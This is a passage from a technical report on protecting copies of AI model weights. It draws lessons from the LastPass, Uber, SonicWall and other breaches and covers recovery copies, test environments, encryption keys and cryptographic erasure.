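LastPass ran its service from physical data centres and used AWS buckets only for backups of its database. Reading a backup took three secrets:

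- an AWS access key, to reach the bucket
- a storage key, to decrypt the files, which LastPass kept in encrypted form with its source code
- another key to decrypt the storage key, which four senior employees kept in their work vaults.

The thief first took over a software developer's work laptop and used the developer's successful login to enter LastPass's development systems. The thief copied 14 of the about 200 source code repositories there, and the copies included the encrypted storage key. GuardDuty, an AWS service that looks for suspicious activity, raised an alert on 11 August 2022, when the developer's account tried commands it had no permission to use. LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day. It never learned how the thief got into the laptop, partly because the thief had tampered with the evidence.

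Also on 12 August, someone broke into the home computer of one of the four employees with the decryption key. (The ICO could not confirm that the same person was behind both intrusions.) The employee, an engineer, was running an outdated version of Plex, a media-streaming program, that had a known security flaw. The thief used the flaw to install software that recorded keystrokes and captured the engineer's master password. A stolen browser cookie, which marked a device as trusted, let the thief skip the second login step. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, as LastPass encouraged staff to do, so the master password opened both.

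LastPass replaced its AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the thief opened the engineer's work vault on 19, 20 and 22 August and presumably found the new keys there. LastPass had initially left the storage key unchanged because it believed the thief could not decrypt it. The engineer's vault held two of the three secrets, which were supposed to be in separate places, and the thief already had the third.

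The thief copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September. On 15 September, LastPass's chief executive told customers there was no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or vaults in the first intrusion.

GuardDuty did not raise an alert about the second intrusion until 15 October, 23 days after the copying stopped. LastPass's security staff could not tell whether the activity was legitimate, so they emailed a list of people responsible for its cloud systems. LastPass had recently separated from its sister company, GoTo, and all but one person on the list worked for GoTo. Nobody was sure who should investigate, and the LastPass security team did not learn of the alert until 2 November. LastPass reported a breach to the ICO on 30 November, and AWS confirmed on 15 December that the thief had taken the database. Customers learned that the thief had their vaults on 22 December,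 125 days after the copying began.

The table shows what the thief obtained about people in the UK.

| Data | People affected | Could the thief read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email and IP addresses | 1,631,410 | Yes |
| Telephone numbers | 248,407 | Yes |
| Names | 159,809 | Yes |
| Physical addresses | 118,103 | Yes |
| Passwords, usernames and notes in vaults | 1,216,107 | Only with the customer's master password |

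The website addresses saved in the vaults were also readable. The passwords had a second layer of encryption, with a key that each customer's device calculated from the master password. LastPass never had that password, so the thief could not steal it from the company. But someone with a copy of a vault can guess master passwords on their own computers for years, with no limit on the number of attempts.

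### Losses and penalties up to 2026

Several investigators believe that thieves have guessed some of the passwords. ThaiCERT's *The 2022 LastPass Data Breach Continues to Fuel Crypto Theft Through 2025* (2025) reports that, according to the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, the thief took about 30 million vaults worldwide and criminals were still cracking them and stealing cryptocurrency in 2025. According to Krebs on Security (2025), US federal agents linked the breach to a $150 million theft in January 2024. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* mentions another $12.38 million taken from LastPass users over two days in December 2024.

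The ICO, by contrast, saw no evidence that anyone had read the encrypted contents of a vault. But it relied extensively on information from LastPass, which cannot see what a thief does with a vault on another computer. The investigators who traced stolen money are therefore probably more reliable on this point, though they also have to infer how a thief obtained each victim's keys.

In November 2025, the ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 for letting senior staff open work vaults on personal devices and link them to personal vaults. It had first proposed a fine of £2,696,745. In the United States, LastPass denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay at least $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million for lost cryptocurrency, according to Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025). The final court hearing on that settlement was due in July 2026. A Canadian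 court has approved another settlement, for US$3 million, according to Silvestre's *Canadians have days left to claim up to $500* (2026).

Stolen weights would be easier to exploit than the customer vaults if the thief also had the backup's key, because weights have no second layer of encryption that depends on millions of separate customers. The thief would then have the whole model. Without the key, the weights would be harder to exploit than the vaults, because nobody can realistically guess a random 256-bit key. An engineer would lose that protection by securing an offline drive with an easily guessed password.

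### Why the copying looked ordinary

Computer Weekly reports that LastPass's logging and alerts were working throughout, but that the thief used an engineer's valid credentials on shared storage, which made the activity hard to tell from legitimate work. Logs record which login made a request but can't show that someone else is using it.

Theft is particularly hard to detect in backups because their normal use looks so much like it. When staff restore a database or move it to another site, a program reads very large files from beginning to end, often at night. If every large download raised an alert, this routine work would cause false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

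The October alert came only when the thief tried something the stolen login was not normally used for. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thinks this was probably an attempt to explore the account. A thief who just copied the backups and left might not have triggered an alert.

Recovery copies of finished model weights are easier to monitor than database backups. A database changes constantly and needs frequent backups, but nobody has to read the recovery copy of a finished model except in an emergency or a planned test. Any other read is suspicious, even with a valid login. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends labelling sensitive storage and monitoring it for unusual access, which for a recovery copy could mean an urgent alert for every read. If the host lets routine software, such as a nightly malware scan, read the copy, a read is no longer suspicious in itself.

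### GoTo and SonicWall

The LastPass thief also took encrypted backups belonging to GoTo, along with an encryption key, from cloud storage that the two companies shared. GoTo disclosed the theft on 23 January 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive, four months after the thief stopped copying from LastPass. The two companies had separate management by then but still stored their backups together.

In 2025 a thief downloaded customers' firewall settings, including encrypted passwords, from a cloud backup service run by the firewall maker SonicWall. SonicWall noticed suspicious downloads in early September and at first said the thief had accessed backups for fewer than 5 per cent of its firewalls. In October it said the breach affected every customer who had used the service. SonicWall detected the theft much faster than LastPass had detected its own, but still took weeks to establish how much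 the thief had taken.

All three companies kept many customers' data in one backup system, so a single intrusion could expose all of it. A cloud host could easily create the same risk by storing the recovery copies of several developers' model weights in one account under one key. A developer should ask its host what else is in that account and who can read it.

### How many recovery copies a finished model needs

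Each extra copy makes a model less likely to be lost and more likely to be stolen. Suppose that every year each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed and a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, and that all these events are independent.

| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 9.6% |

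A second copy of the weights removes almost all the risk of losing them. A third or fourth copy reduces that risk only slightly further, but each adds nearly as much risk of theft as the one before.

Real copies are not independent, though. If one administrator's login can delete every copy, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that an attacker steals it and does so, the chance of losing everything is at least 0.5 per cent however many copies there are. Putting the second copy where that login cannot delete it therefore reduces the risk of loss much more than adding a third. Copies with the same defences also add less to the risk of theft than the table suggests.

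Two recovery copies besides the primary are probably enough for the developer. One can be an immutable backup in a separate cloud account, and the other an encrypted offline drive at a different site. The drive protects against an attack on the cloud provider or a billing dispute that closes the account.

A host can often manage with fewer copies. The comparison below is for a 1 TB model in three regions with a network link of 10 gigabits per second, and it assumes that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

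| Approach | Extra places to steal from | Time to get the weights back | Monthly storage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standby replica in each region | 3 | A few minutes at most | $60 | Damage to the original can spread to the replica |
| One immutable backup for all regions | 1 | About 15 minutes | $20 | Staff have to protect and test it |
| Copying from another region | 0 | About 15 minutes | None | Fails if an attack reaches every region |
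| Downloading from the developer | 0 | About 15 minutes, plus approval | None | Depends on the developer's systems and staff |

Storage costs should hardly affect the decision, and neither should the cost of a download, which would be $90 at 9 cents per gigabyte. Idle GPUs cost more. If a region has 200 machines with eight GPUs each, at $2 per GPU per hour, a 15-minute wait wastes $800. If a replica prevents one such wait a year and costs $240 to store, the host saves $560 but has one more copy to defend. Even though lost sales could make the wait considerably more expensive, the savings don't justify the extra copy for most frontier models.

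The wait may not interrupt the service. If a region loses only its primary copy, machines with the weights in memory or in a local cache can keep answering requests, and only new machines have to wait. If the whole region fails, its local replica fails too, and the host has to send requests to other regions, where the machines already have the weights. A replica in a region without spare GPUs doesn't help either, because nothing there can run it.

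Downloading from the developer is slower in practice than the table implies. Attackers could target a permanently open download route, so the developer should keep it closed and require two people to approve each use. If the approvers are asleep, recovery could take hours. The transfer alone takes over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. The host and developer should agree on a maximum recovery time and rehearse the recovery.

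For most hosts with several regions, the best arrangement is probably to restore lost weights from a surviving region, download them from the developer if that fails, and keep no separate backup. A host that cannot wait for the developer to respond should keep one immutable copy. In the earlier example of 786 copies, either choice would replace all 180 snapshots.

Some models need more than this. A customer with an air-gapped system cannot download anything, so it needs a local recovery copy or a supplier who can deliver an encrypted drive quickly. A customer who has fine-tuned a model may have the only copy of that version. A model in training changes every day and needs recent backups, ideally stored apart from the training data because, as Clark points out, losing both makes recovery much harder. A customer may also want a safeguard in case the developer goes out of business, such as an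 encrypted copy held by a neutral company.

### Setting up and testing a recovery copy

Most of the protection comes from keeping the recovery copy away from the people and programs that run the model. The settings below would have blocked or exposed several steps of the LastPass theft.

| Setting | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Put the copy in an account used for nothing else, with its own administrators. | Log in as a production administrator and try to read and delete a test file there. Both attempts should fail. |
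| Encrypt it with a key that protects no other data. Let different people manage the key and the storage. | List everything each person can reach, including what is in their password manager. Nobody should have both. |
| Allow reading only from approved machines, with logins that expire. | Try a valid login from an ordinary laptop. |
| Apply an immutable lock in the stricter mode, and renew it monthly. | Try to delete a locked test file with the most powerful login available. |
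| Exclude the account from snapshot schedules, replication rules and routine scans. | Compare the number of copies with the inventory each month. |
| Send an urgent alert for any read, and for any request to delete the key. | Read a test file without warning the team, and time the response. |

Expiring logins should also be restricted to approved machines, because a login that works for one hour would let a thief copy about 4.5 TB at 10 gigabits per second. The alert test should run until the right person has started to investigate. At LastPass, an email reached a mailing list on the first day, but the security team did not hear about it for 18 days.

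A backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete, or its key may be missing. A restore test for weights could work as follows:

1. Two people approve the test, and staff add an inventory entry for the temporary copy that expires within a day.
2. Someone who did not set up the backup restores it to an isolated machine, using only the written instructions.
3. That person checks the files against the hash in the inventory.
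4. The machine loads the model and answers a fixed set of questions. A correct hash proves that the weights are intact, but the model also needs its configuration files and compatible software.
5. Staff record how long everything took, delete the temporary copy and confirm that no snapshot of the machine remains.

Since the weights do not change, a full test every three to six months is probably enough, plus another after any change to the keys, accounts or serving software. At least one test a year should assume that the company's normal login system is down, because an attacker who could destroy the primary copy may have disabled the login system too. Staff will then find out whether the emergency login works and who has it.

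## Copies in development, test and staging environments

Engineers need easy access to test copies, unlike recovery copies, which can stay locked away for months. Companies therefore tend to protect development, test and staging systems less well than production systems. When these systems hold ordinary business data, companies usually replace the sensitive parts with invented values. That does not work for model weights, but many tests of a hosted model don't need the real weights.

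### Why test systems get real data and weaker protection

Engineers copy production data because it is quick and realistic. In *What's In Your Development Database?* (2024), Ozar, a database consultant, describes the drawbacks of the alternatives. Clients who build fake records struggle to reproduce some performance problems because the records are too evenly distributed and lack the odd things real customers do. Masking, which replaces names and other sensitive values in a real database, keeps the distribution, but someone has to mark every sensitive column, keep the list up to date and wait for the software to process the data.

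The copies then outlast the test. In *The test site that holds your real customers*, Heaton (2026), a consultant, describes a typical case rather than an investigation of one company. An engineer sets up a copy of the live system for a week, and it is still online eight months later. The engineer skipped the second login step because it got in the way, and the team shares one password. Nobody installs updates, since no outage draws attention to the system. It has no owner, because the person who created it finished the task and moved on.

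*The State of the Database Landscape* (2024), a survey by Redgate, which sells database tools, gives figures for the difference in protection. Its 3,849 respondents said which measures their organisations used.

| Measure | Development and testing | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Access based on a person's role | 53% | 66% |
| Encryption | 41% | 53% |
| Auditing and logging | 42% | 60% |
| Regular security assessments | 34% | 51% |

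Logging has the largest gap of the four, so a theft from a test system is more likely to go unrecorded. Responsibility was also vague, with several roles or the whole IT department sharing it in 44 per cent of answers.

### What surveys of test data can support

The most quoted figures on breaches come from Perforce, which sells data-masking software under the name Delphix. Perforce (2024) reported that 54 per cent of organisations had experienced a breach or theft involving sensitive data in non-production systems. The share was 60 per cent in *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (Perforce, 2025) and 34 per cent in *High Confidence, Persistent Risk* (Perforce, 2026).

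The fall in reported breaches is more likely to come from a change in who answered the survey than from test systems becoming that much safer in a year. The question covers breaches at any time in the past, so the share could not fall for a fixed group of organisations. Rosen, Millenacker and Taskaya (2026), in *A Letter from the Authors*, explain that they expanded the survey from 280 to 518 business leaders to represent more job functions. Other answers changed just as sharply. The share who said that protecting test data slows innovation fell from 61 per cent in 2025 to 14 per cent in Perforce's *Why Data Protection Breaks Down in Practice* (2026).

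In Perforce's *Respondents Snapshot* (2026), 89 per cent of respondents work for organisations with at least 5,000 employees, so the sample leans heavily towards large companies. Perforce also counts data analysis and AI training as non-production, so none of its figures is a breach rate for test systems alone.

In the 2026 edition, 99 per cent of organisations had a policy on masking, but 84 per cent allowed exceptions. The second figure may overstate the problem, because the most common exception, at 48 per cent, was data minimisation, which normally means using less sensitive data. It is more worrying that 29 per cent allowed exceptions whenever the business accepted the risk.

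K2view (2026), another seller of masking software, announced that 76 per cent of organisations had a "sensitive-data incident" outside production within three years. That figure is high mainly because the term includes internal compliance failures, which 71 per cent reported. Only 7 per cent reported a confirmed data breach. The announcement does not give the sample size.

Ozar's poll comes closest to an independent study, since he does not sell masking software, but it was informal and his readers chose whether to answer. About half of respondents let developers use unaltered production data, down from about two-thirds five years earlier. Redgate's *2025 State of the Database Landscape* reports a similar improvement, with the share of organisations that have no approach to sensitive test data falling from 35 to 14 per cent in a year.

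Together, the surveys are good evidence that real data is common in test systems, but they don't support any particular breach rate. They also concern customer records, which are harder to keep track of than weights.

### Uber's old backups

The 2016 Uber breach often appears in discussions of test data, and Nevo and colleagues cite it as a theft of backups from a non-production environment. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It alleges that Uber kept full and partial database backups, among other files, in a set of AWS buckets, but it never calls this storage a test system.

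An Uber engineer had left an AWS access key in plain text in code on GitHub. The code was in a private repository, but engineers reached it through personal GitHub accounts. Uber did not require a second login step for those accounts or forbid reused passwords. The intruders said they got in with passwords that had leaked from other companies. They found the key and downloaded 16 files between 13 October and 15 November 2016.

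The files held about 25.6 million names and email addresses, 22.1 million names and mobile numbers, and 607,000 names and driving licence numbers. Uber had collected nearly all of this data before July 2015, at least 15 months before the downloads began, and stored it in unencrypted backup files.

Uber found out on about 14 November, when one of the intruders wrote to demand a six-figure sum. It paid $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and waited a year to tell the people affected. It also did not tell the FTC, which was already investigating a May 2014 theft from the same storage, in which an intruder had used a key that an engineer posted publicly on GitHub. The FTC later negotiated a stricter settlement, under which Uber could face civil penalties if it failed to report certain future incidents.

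The intruders in this case got from code to backups, and a similar route could expose model weights. A test script often contains a key so that it can fetch a model without anyone logging in. If that key can also read the primary copy or its backups, anyone who obtains the script may be able to take the weights from there.

### Test systems that hold the data, and test systems that lead to it

In 2026, someone gained access to a test system in Singapore that held real data. The Singapore Land Authority's *Security Incident Involving an IBM-managed Cloud Environment* (2026) says IBM told the agency about the access to the test environment, which IBM ran for the agency's property registration systems. The data set dated from 1998, and staff had updated it periodically since. It should have contained only mock and anonymised records, but the security news site teiss reports that it also held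 the names, identity numbers and former property addresses of about 70,000 people.

The test environment had no connection to the live systems, so the intruder did not reach them, but the copy in the test environment was still exposed. The agency also depended on its supplier to detect and report the intrusion, as a developer would depend on a host.

A larger case followed in November. Lojo (2026), in *Rakuten Securities Breach Exposed Customer Data in Staging*, reports that hackers stole unmasked customer data from a staging system at the Japanese broker. DataRidge's *Passkeys Won't Save You From a Leaky Test Environment* reports that about 4.47 million accounts had personal and financial details exposed. More than 90 per cent of the broker's customers already signed in with passkeys, which are much harder to steal than passwords, but passkeys only secure logins and cannot protect a copy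 of the database.

Microsoft's case was different because the attackers used the test system only to reach data stored elsewhere. Microsoft (2024) says that a Russian state group known as Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step. The group then read Microsoft employees' email.

A host needs to guard against both kinds of theft. Removing the weights from a staging system prevents a theft like the one in Singapore, but not the second kind if the staging system's login can still read the production bucket. The host should therefore remove that permission as well.

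### Where test copies of weights come from

The same habits can put weights in poorly protected places. The likeliest sources are:

- a staging cluster, which usually stays up all year
- a load test, in which every machine of a temporary cluster may cache the weights
- trials of compression and compilers, which produce several builds that engineers reject but may not delete
- evaluation and red-team copies, for people who look for dangerous abilities or try to defeat the safeguards, sometimes on a version with fewer safeguards
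- fine-tuning experiments, which save a new checkpoint every few hours
- a customer's pilot, which can put the weights on the machines of a company that never becomes a paying customer. (The leaked Mistral model came from an early customer.)

At the $2 per GPU per hour assumed earlier, a forgotten eight-GPU test server costs about $11,500 a month, so someone will probably ask about the bill. But if the engineer shuts down the server and leaves its disk, the disk still holds the weights a thief would want. Storing a 1 TB model costs only about $20 a month, and nobody asks about a charge that small.

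### Why masking does not work on weights

Even for ordinary data, masking and synthetic data have limits. *Preproduction Deploys* (2021) gives the usual advice to remove personal data while copying a database to staging, but notes that true de-identification is difficult and instead recommends erasing or randomising the fields that identify people. Generating synthetic data often requires access to the real data, a common prerequisite among the 37 approaches that *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (2026), a systematic review, drew from 75 publications.

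Software can replace customers' names in a test database with little loss to the tester, because most tests don't depend on the names. Model weights can't be masked this way, because the numbers a thief wants are the same ones that produce the answers. Scrambling them enough to make the model worthless to a thief leaves the engineer testing a different model, and smaller changes that keep the answers good leave a derived copy that is still worth stealing.

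A model with random weights takes up the same memory as the real one, and it runs at roughly the same speed because a GPU does nearly the same arithmetic whatever the numbers are. Random weights are therefore a good guide to a model server's speed, unlike random customer records, which are a poor guide to a database's speed.

### Four substitutes and the tests they suit

**Random weights of the same shape** as the real ones are suitable for load tests. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has a loader that fills a model with random values and downloads nothing. SGLang, a similar program, needs only the model's configuration file for this, according to its *Benchmark and Profiling*. Testers can then measure the delay before the first token and the number of tokens per second. SGLang's documentation recommends sending at least five times as many requests as the server handles at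 once.

These loaders skip the download, so they don't test storage, caches or start-up. To test those, the host can create files of random numbers with the same names, sizes and tensor shapes as the real weight files and send them through the normal delivery system. Staff should label them as fakes, or the next search for stray copies will flag them. The configuration file also needs some protection, because it reveals the model's architecture.

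Random weights give misleading results in a few situations:

- The model produces gibberish and may never stop, so testers have to set the length of each answer.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights determine which sub-networks handle each token. Random ones may spread the work across the GPUs differently.
- Some servers save time by letting a small model draft the answer and the large one check it. A random model would reject nearly every draft, so the server would look slower than it is.
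- Damage to the files is hard to spot when the output is nonsense anyway. Testers can generate the same random weights on a machine known to work, and compare the two outputs.

One short measurement on a production machine can show how far the random model's speed is from the real one's.

**A small open model** is enough for integration tests, which check that parts of a service, such as logins, billing, usage limits, logs and the format of requests, work together. These tests need sensible text, but how clever it is hardly matters. If a test also depends on the large model's architecture, SGLang can run a version of that model cut down to, for example, two layers, with random weights.

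**A remote interface** suits tests of quality, because the tester gets only the model's answers while the model stays in its protected environment. RAND noted in 2024 that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, so interfaces that resist copying can serve them. Most red-teaming works this way, and most customer pilots can too. The host needs to limit requests, because someone could use a very large set of answers to train an imitation.

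An interface can also help to test new serving software with the real model. The host installs the software on one machine inside the production cluster, sends it no customer requests, and lets testers query it remotely. The machine holds a real copy of the weights, but it has the same defences as the other machines in the cluster.

The remaining tests need **a real copy with an end date**. Engineers have to compress a model to four bits to find out how much accuracy it loses. Researchers who study a model's internal activity need more than its outputs, and so do engineers who fine-tune it, unless the host offers fine-tuning as a service inside the protected environment. The copy should have production-level controls, a named owner, an inventory entry and an expiry date. It should also be on a disk that no backup schedule covers, because otherwise snapshots will remain after the copy is deleted.

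### Sorting one host's test list

A host can sort its tests with three questions, asked in this order:

1. Would the result change if the weights were different? If not, use random weights or a small model.
2. If it would, are the model's answers enough? If so, use a remote interface.
3. If they are not, how many days does the tester need the files? Create a real copy for that long.

Suppose the host in the earlier example, which kept a full copy of its 1 TB model in each of three staging systems, runs 12 tests every quarter.

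| Test | What to use | Real copies in test systems |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | Random weights | None |
| Installation on new machines | Full-size random files | None |
| Switching to another region | Full-size random files | None |
| Logins, billing and usage limits | Small open model | None |
| Request logs and links to other tools | Small open model | None |
| Answer quality after a software update | Remote interface to one production machine | None |
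| Red-teaming with prompts | Remote interface | None |
| Customer's pilot | Remote interface, with a login that expires | None |
| Four-bit compression | Real copy | 2 for 5 days |
| Compiler for a new type of GPU | Random weights for speed, then a real copy for accuracy | 2 for 3 days |
| Fine-tuning experiment | Small model to debug the software, then a real copy | 2 for 10 days |
| Study of the model's internal activity | Real copy | 1 for 4 days |

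Three of the last four tests need two copies because each produces a changed version alongside the original. (If the fine-tuning run saves more checkpoints, those count too.)

A "copy-day" is one copy kept for one day. The three permanent staging copies added up to 1,095 copy-days a year. The new list needs 40 a quarter (10 + 6 + 20 + 4), or 160 a year, 85 per cent less. On an average day, test systems would hold 0.4 real copies instead of three. All of them could be in one well-guarded account, whereas the staging copies were in three regions.

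Under this plan, staff have to maintain the fake files, and some faults will appear only with the real model. So the host should finish each release by starting the real model on one production machine and testing it with a fixed set of questions before any customer can use it. A small host that runs two or three tests a year may find it simpler to run them all on a production machine.

The saving also depends on people deleting the real copies on time. If an engineer forgets to delete one compressed build for a year, it adds 365 copy-days, more than twice the total for all the planned tests.

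## Encrypting, expiring and deleting copies

Someone will eventually forget to delete a copy of the weights. How useful that copy is to a thief depends largely on who can use its encryption key, what else the key decrypts and whether the key still exists. If the keys are well designed, a developer can make even unlisted copies unreadable by destroying the key they depend on.

### One key or several

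In envelope encryption, the wrapping key encrypts the data keys. It rarely leaves the key service, so a "leak" usually means that an intruder has a login with permission to use the key. The table shows what an intruder could decrypt after one such leak in the earlier example of 786 copies. It leaves out the 600 node caches, which are on the machines' own disks and encrypted separately.

| Wrapping keys | Number | Copies one leak can open | If staff lose or delete a key |
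|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 1 | All 186, and any other model under the same key | Every region and every backup is affected |
| One per region | 3 | 62 | One region is affected, including its backups |
| One per region and purpose (serving, recovery, testing) | 9 | 1, 60 or 1 | Backups survive the loss of a serving key |
| The same nine, with a new set for each model version | 9 per version | 1, 60 or 1, all of one version | Other versions are unaffected |

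Regional keys limit the damage from a theft of customer records because each region holds different people's data. But every copy of a model version is the same, so a thief who can open one copy gains as much as one who can open all 186. Regional keys for weights mainly keep a mistake in one region from stopping service in the others.

Splitting keys by purpose makes theft harder. An intruder with a tester's login who finds a forgotten backup could open it with a shared key, but not with a key limited to testing. Splitting keys by version limits a thief to one model. It also makes retirement easier, because staff can destroy a retired model's key without losing access to current models.

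Using separate keys for each version and purpose means more permissions to manage and more chances of a leak. However, a leaked key is useless without a copy it opens, and a single shared key would probably have more users and so be more likely to leak. For most hosts, separate keys are worth the extra work.

Cloud platforms often keep encryption keys separate by region. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, the service stores and uses each key only in the location that the customer selects. AWS also offers multi-Region keys, which have replicas in several regions. These simplify recovery in another region but are slow to delete. Customers must delete all the replicas first, and the waiting period for the primary key starts only when the last replica is gone. With the default 30-day wait for each stage, deletion takes about 60 days.

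### Who should hold the keys

The developer and the host also have to agree on who controls the wrapping keys.

| Where the key is | What the developer can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's default key | Nothing directly | The provider's customers cannot delete it |
| Host's account | Ask the host to disable or destroy it | The developer has to trust the host |
| Developer's account on the same cloud | Cut off the host and see when it uses the key | A mistake by the developer can interrupt the service |
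| Developer's own system outside the cloud | Refuse any request for the key | New machines may be unable to start if that system fails |

The default key is a poor choice for weights because AWS does not let customers delete the keys it manages for them. In its key management guidance, AWS recommends customer-managed keys for anyone who wants full control over a key's life cycle.

Keeping the key outside the cloud gives the developer the most control, but it also makes the developer responsible for part of the host's service. A key system that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A machine that starts during an outage cannot open an encrypted disk, but machines that are already running can usually keep using theirs, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. When AWS attaches an encrypted disk to a virtual machine, it decrypts the disk's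 data key and keeps it in the machine's hardware until someone detaches the disk, so disabling or deleting the wrapping key while the disk is attached has no immediate effect.

This is useful in an outage, but it also means that a compromised host's machines can keep reading the weights for a time after the developer cuts the host off. Anyone who saved a decrypted data key can also keep using it. A developer-held key therefore protects stored copies, such as snapshots and backups, much better than copies in use. A developer could also release keys only to verified hardware, as the Weight Custody Manifest of September 2026 proposes. Pogorelec notes, however, that the manifest's checks cannot detect an attacker who has extracted a valid signing key from a chip.

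A reasonable compromise is for the developer to hold the keys for recovery copies, which staff seldom need in a hurry, and for the host to hold the keys for serving copies. A host that cannot be trusted with a serving key probably should not run the model, because its machines have to decrypt the weights to run it.

### When destroying a key counts as deletion

Cryptographic erasure means destroying every copy of a key so that nobody can read the data it protects. The encrypted files stay where they are. The current US guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2), which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote for NIST and which replaced a 2014 version in September 2025. It covers three levels of erasure:

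- **Clear** protects against simple recovery through the device's normal interface, for example by overwriting the data.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with advanced laboratory techniques but usually leaves the device usable.
- **Destroy** does the same and leaves the device unusable.

Cryptographic erasure is a form of purge. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard say that it may be the only viable option for cloud storage, because customers cannot reach the physical disks. The draft sets these conditions, which carry over directly to weights:

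1. **Encryption came first.** The data was encrypted before anyone stored it, and so were all the copies in question. If someone put weights on an unencrypted disk and turned on encryption later, readable remnants may still be there.
2. **Every copy of the key is gone.** This includes backups and any copy in escrow, meaning one that a third party holds for emergencies.
3. **The wrapping key can stand in for the data keys.** If the data keys exist only in encrypted form, destroying the wrapping key is enough.
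4. **The encryption is strong.** Someone who keeps the encrypted file can go on attacking it, so the protection lasts only as long as the key and the algorithm do.

The final version calls for a security strength of at least 128 bits, according to BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software. NIST says the revision also clarifies when organisations may rely on externally managed keys, which the draft expresses doubts about.

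The second condition is often the hardest to meet. Google backs up all the key material in its service. If an AWS customer keeps keys in a dedicated cluster of security hardware, backups of that cluster may still contain a key after AWS has deleted it. If a key is held in an outside system, deleting the cloud's entry for it doesn't delete the key itself unless the two systems coordinate. A developer that created and uploaded its own key may still have the original. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* warns that re-importing the original key material restores the key. AWS customers can also restore deleted key material by re-importing it if they uploaded it originally, but deleting the whole key is final for the symmetric keys that normally protect stored data.

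Cryptographic erasure is particularly useful for untracked copies because destroying a key doesn't require knowing where the copies are. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its sensitive data is, and every method that works on one file or disk at a time depends on this. If a support engineer took a snapshot of an encrypted disk and forgot about it, the snapshot is normally under the same key and becomes unreadable when that key is destroyed. An encrypted copy on a thief's computer also becomes useless, as long as the thief never had the data key.

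Destroying the encryption key also resolves a conflict between immutable backups and a duty to delete. Suppose staff have locked a backup for a year, but the developer's contract requires deletion within 60 days of the model's retirement. Nobody can remove the file in time, but the lock does not cover the key, so the host can destroy the key and leave the unreadable file to expire. The EU code requires developers to track weights until they are securely deleted. NIST's guidance gives developers a good argument that destroying the key counts as secure deletion, although the guidance does not bind the EU. The method is unsuitable if the lock exists because a law requires the data to stay readable.

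### Retiring one model version

Suppose the host in the earlier example retires a version that has its own serving and recovery keys in every region. The test team encrypted its three staging copies with its own key. The host also has four copies not counted earlier: a standby replica, an immutable backup, a container package and a four-bit build. That makes 790 copies in total. The table shows what happens if the host destroys the version's serving and recovery keys and does nothing else.

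| Copy | Number | Readable afterwards? | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily snapshots | 90 | No | Let them expire |
| Cross-region snapshots | 90 | No, if the other region's key is gone too | Let them expire |
| Standby replica on an unattached disk | 1 | No | Delete the disk |
| Immutable backup | 1 | No | Delete the file when the lock ends |
| Primary copies on attached disks | 3 | Until someone detaches the disks | Detach and delete the disks |
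| Node caches | 600 | Yes, because the software decrypted the weights before saving them locally | Shut down the deployment and check the nodes |
| Staging copies under the test team's key | 3 | Yes | Delete them or destroy that key |
| Container package under the registry's key | 1 | Yes | Delete it from the registry and all mirrors |
| Four-bit build under another key | 1 | Yes | Delete it |
| A thief's decrypted copy | Unknown | Yes | Nothing will help |

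Destroying the keys makes 182 copies unreadable at once. The three primary copies also become unreadable when someone detaches their disks. The other 605 copies remain readable, but shutting down the deployment normally removes the 600 caches among them, leaving five. If the host shut down the deployment and deleted the primary disks but kept the keys, 187 copies would remain, so it also needs to destroy the keys.

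A failed machine's disk may still hold cached weights. Overwriting flash disks is unreliable because, as Chandramouli and Hibbard warn, they have spare cells that ordinary write commands cannot reach. If staff turn on the disk's own encryption before first using it, they can later erase the disk by destroying the key, provided the disk still responds. Otherwise they have to destroy the disk.

The order of the steps matters, since a destroyed key cannot be recovered:

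1. If anyone intends to keep the model, confirm that the preserved copy opens under a different key.
2. Shut down the deployment, detach the disks and delete the copies under other keys.
3. Disable the version's keys, which staff can still reverse, and watch the logs for failed requests. Google recommends this step to avoid outages, but it can also reveal untracked copies. A forgotten test server that tries to open its disk will cause an error that shows which account it is in.
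4. Schedule the destruction of the keys in every region, and set an alarm for any attempt to use or restore them.
5. Keep the inventory entries open until the last key is gone and the last readable copy has been removed.

A copy that nobody opens causes no errors in step 3, so copies may exist even if no errors appear. Google suggests matching the length of this step to how often people use the key. If a process runs every quarter, the key should stay disabled until that process has run successfully without it. AWS does not record how many items a key has encrypted, so the host may never know how many copies it erased.

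### Expiry dates and recovery periods

Expiry rules limit how long a forgotten copy lasts, even before anyone retires the model. Different kinds of copies need different rules, and most of these rules have gaps.

A lifecycle rule on a storage bucket deletes files automatically once they reach a certain age. It suits test folders and rejected builds but not the primary copy, which would disappear while customers were using the model. The rule has to cover the pieces of unfinished uploads separately, as well as old versions if the bucket keeps them.

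**Node caches.** A cache should expire when no program has loaded the model for a set time, such as seven days. An age limit alone would force busy machines to download the same weights repeatedly.

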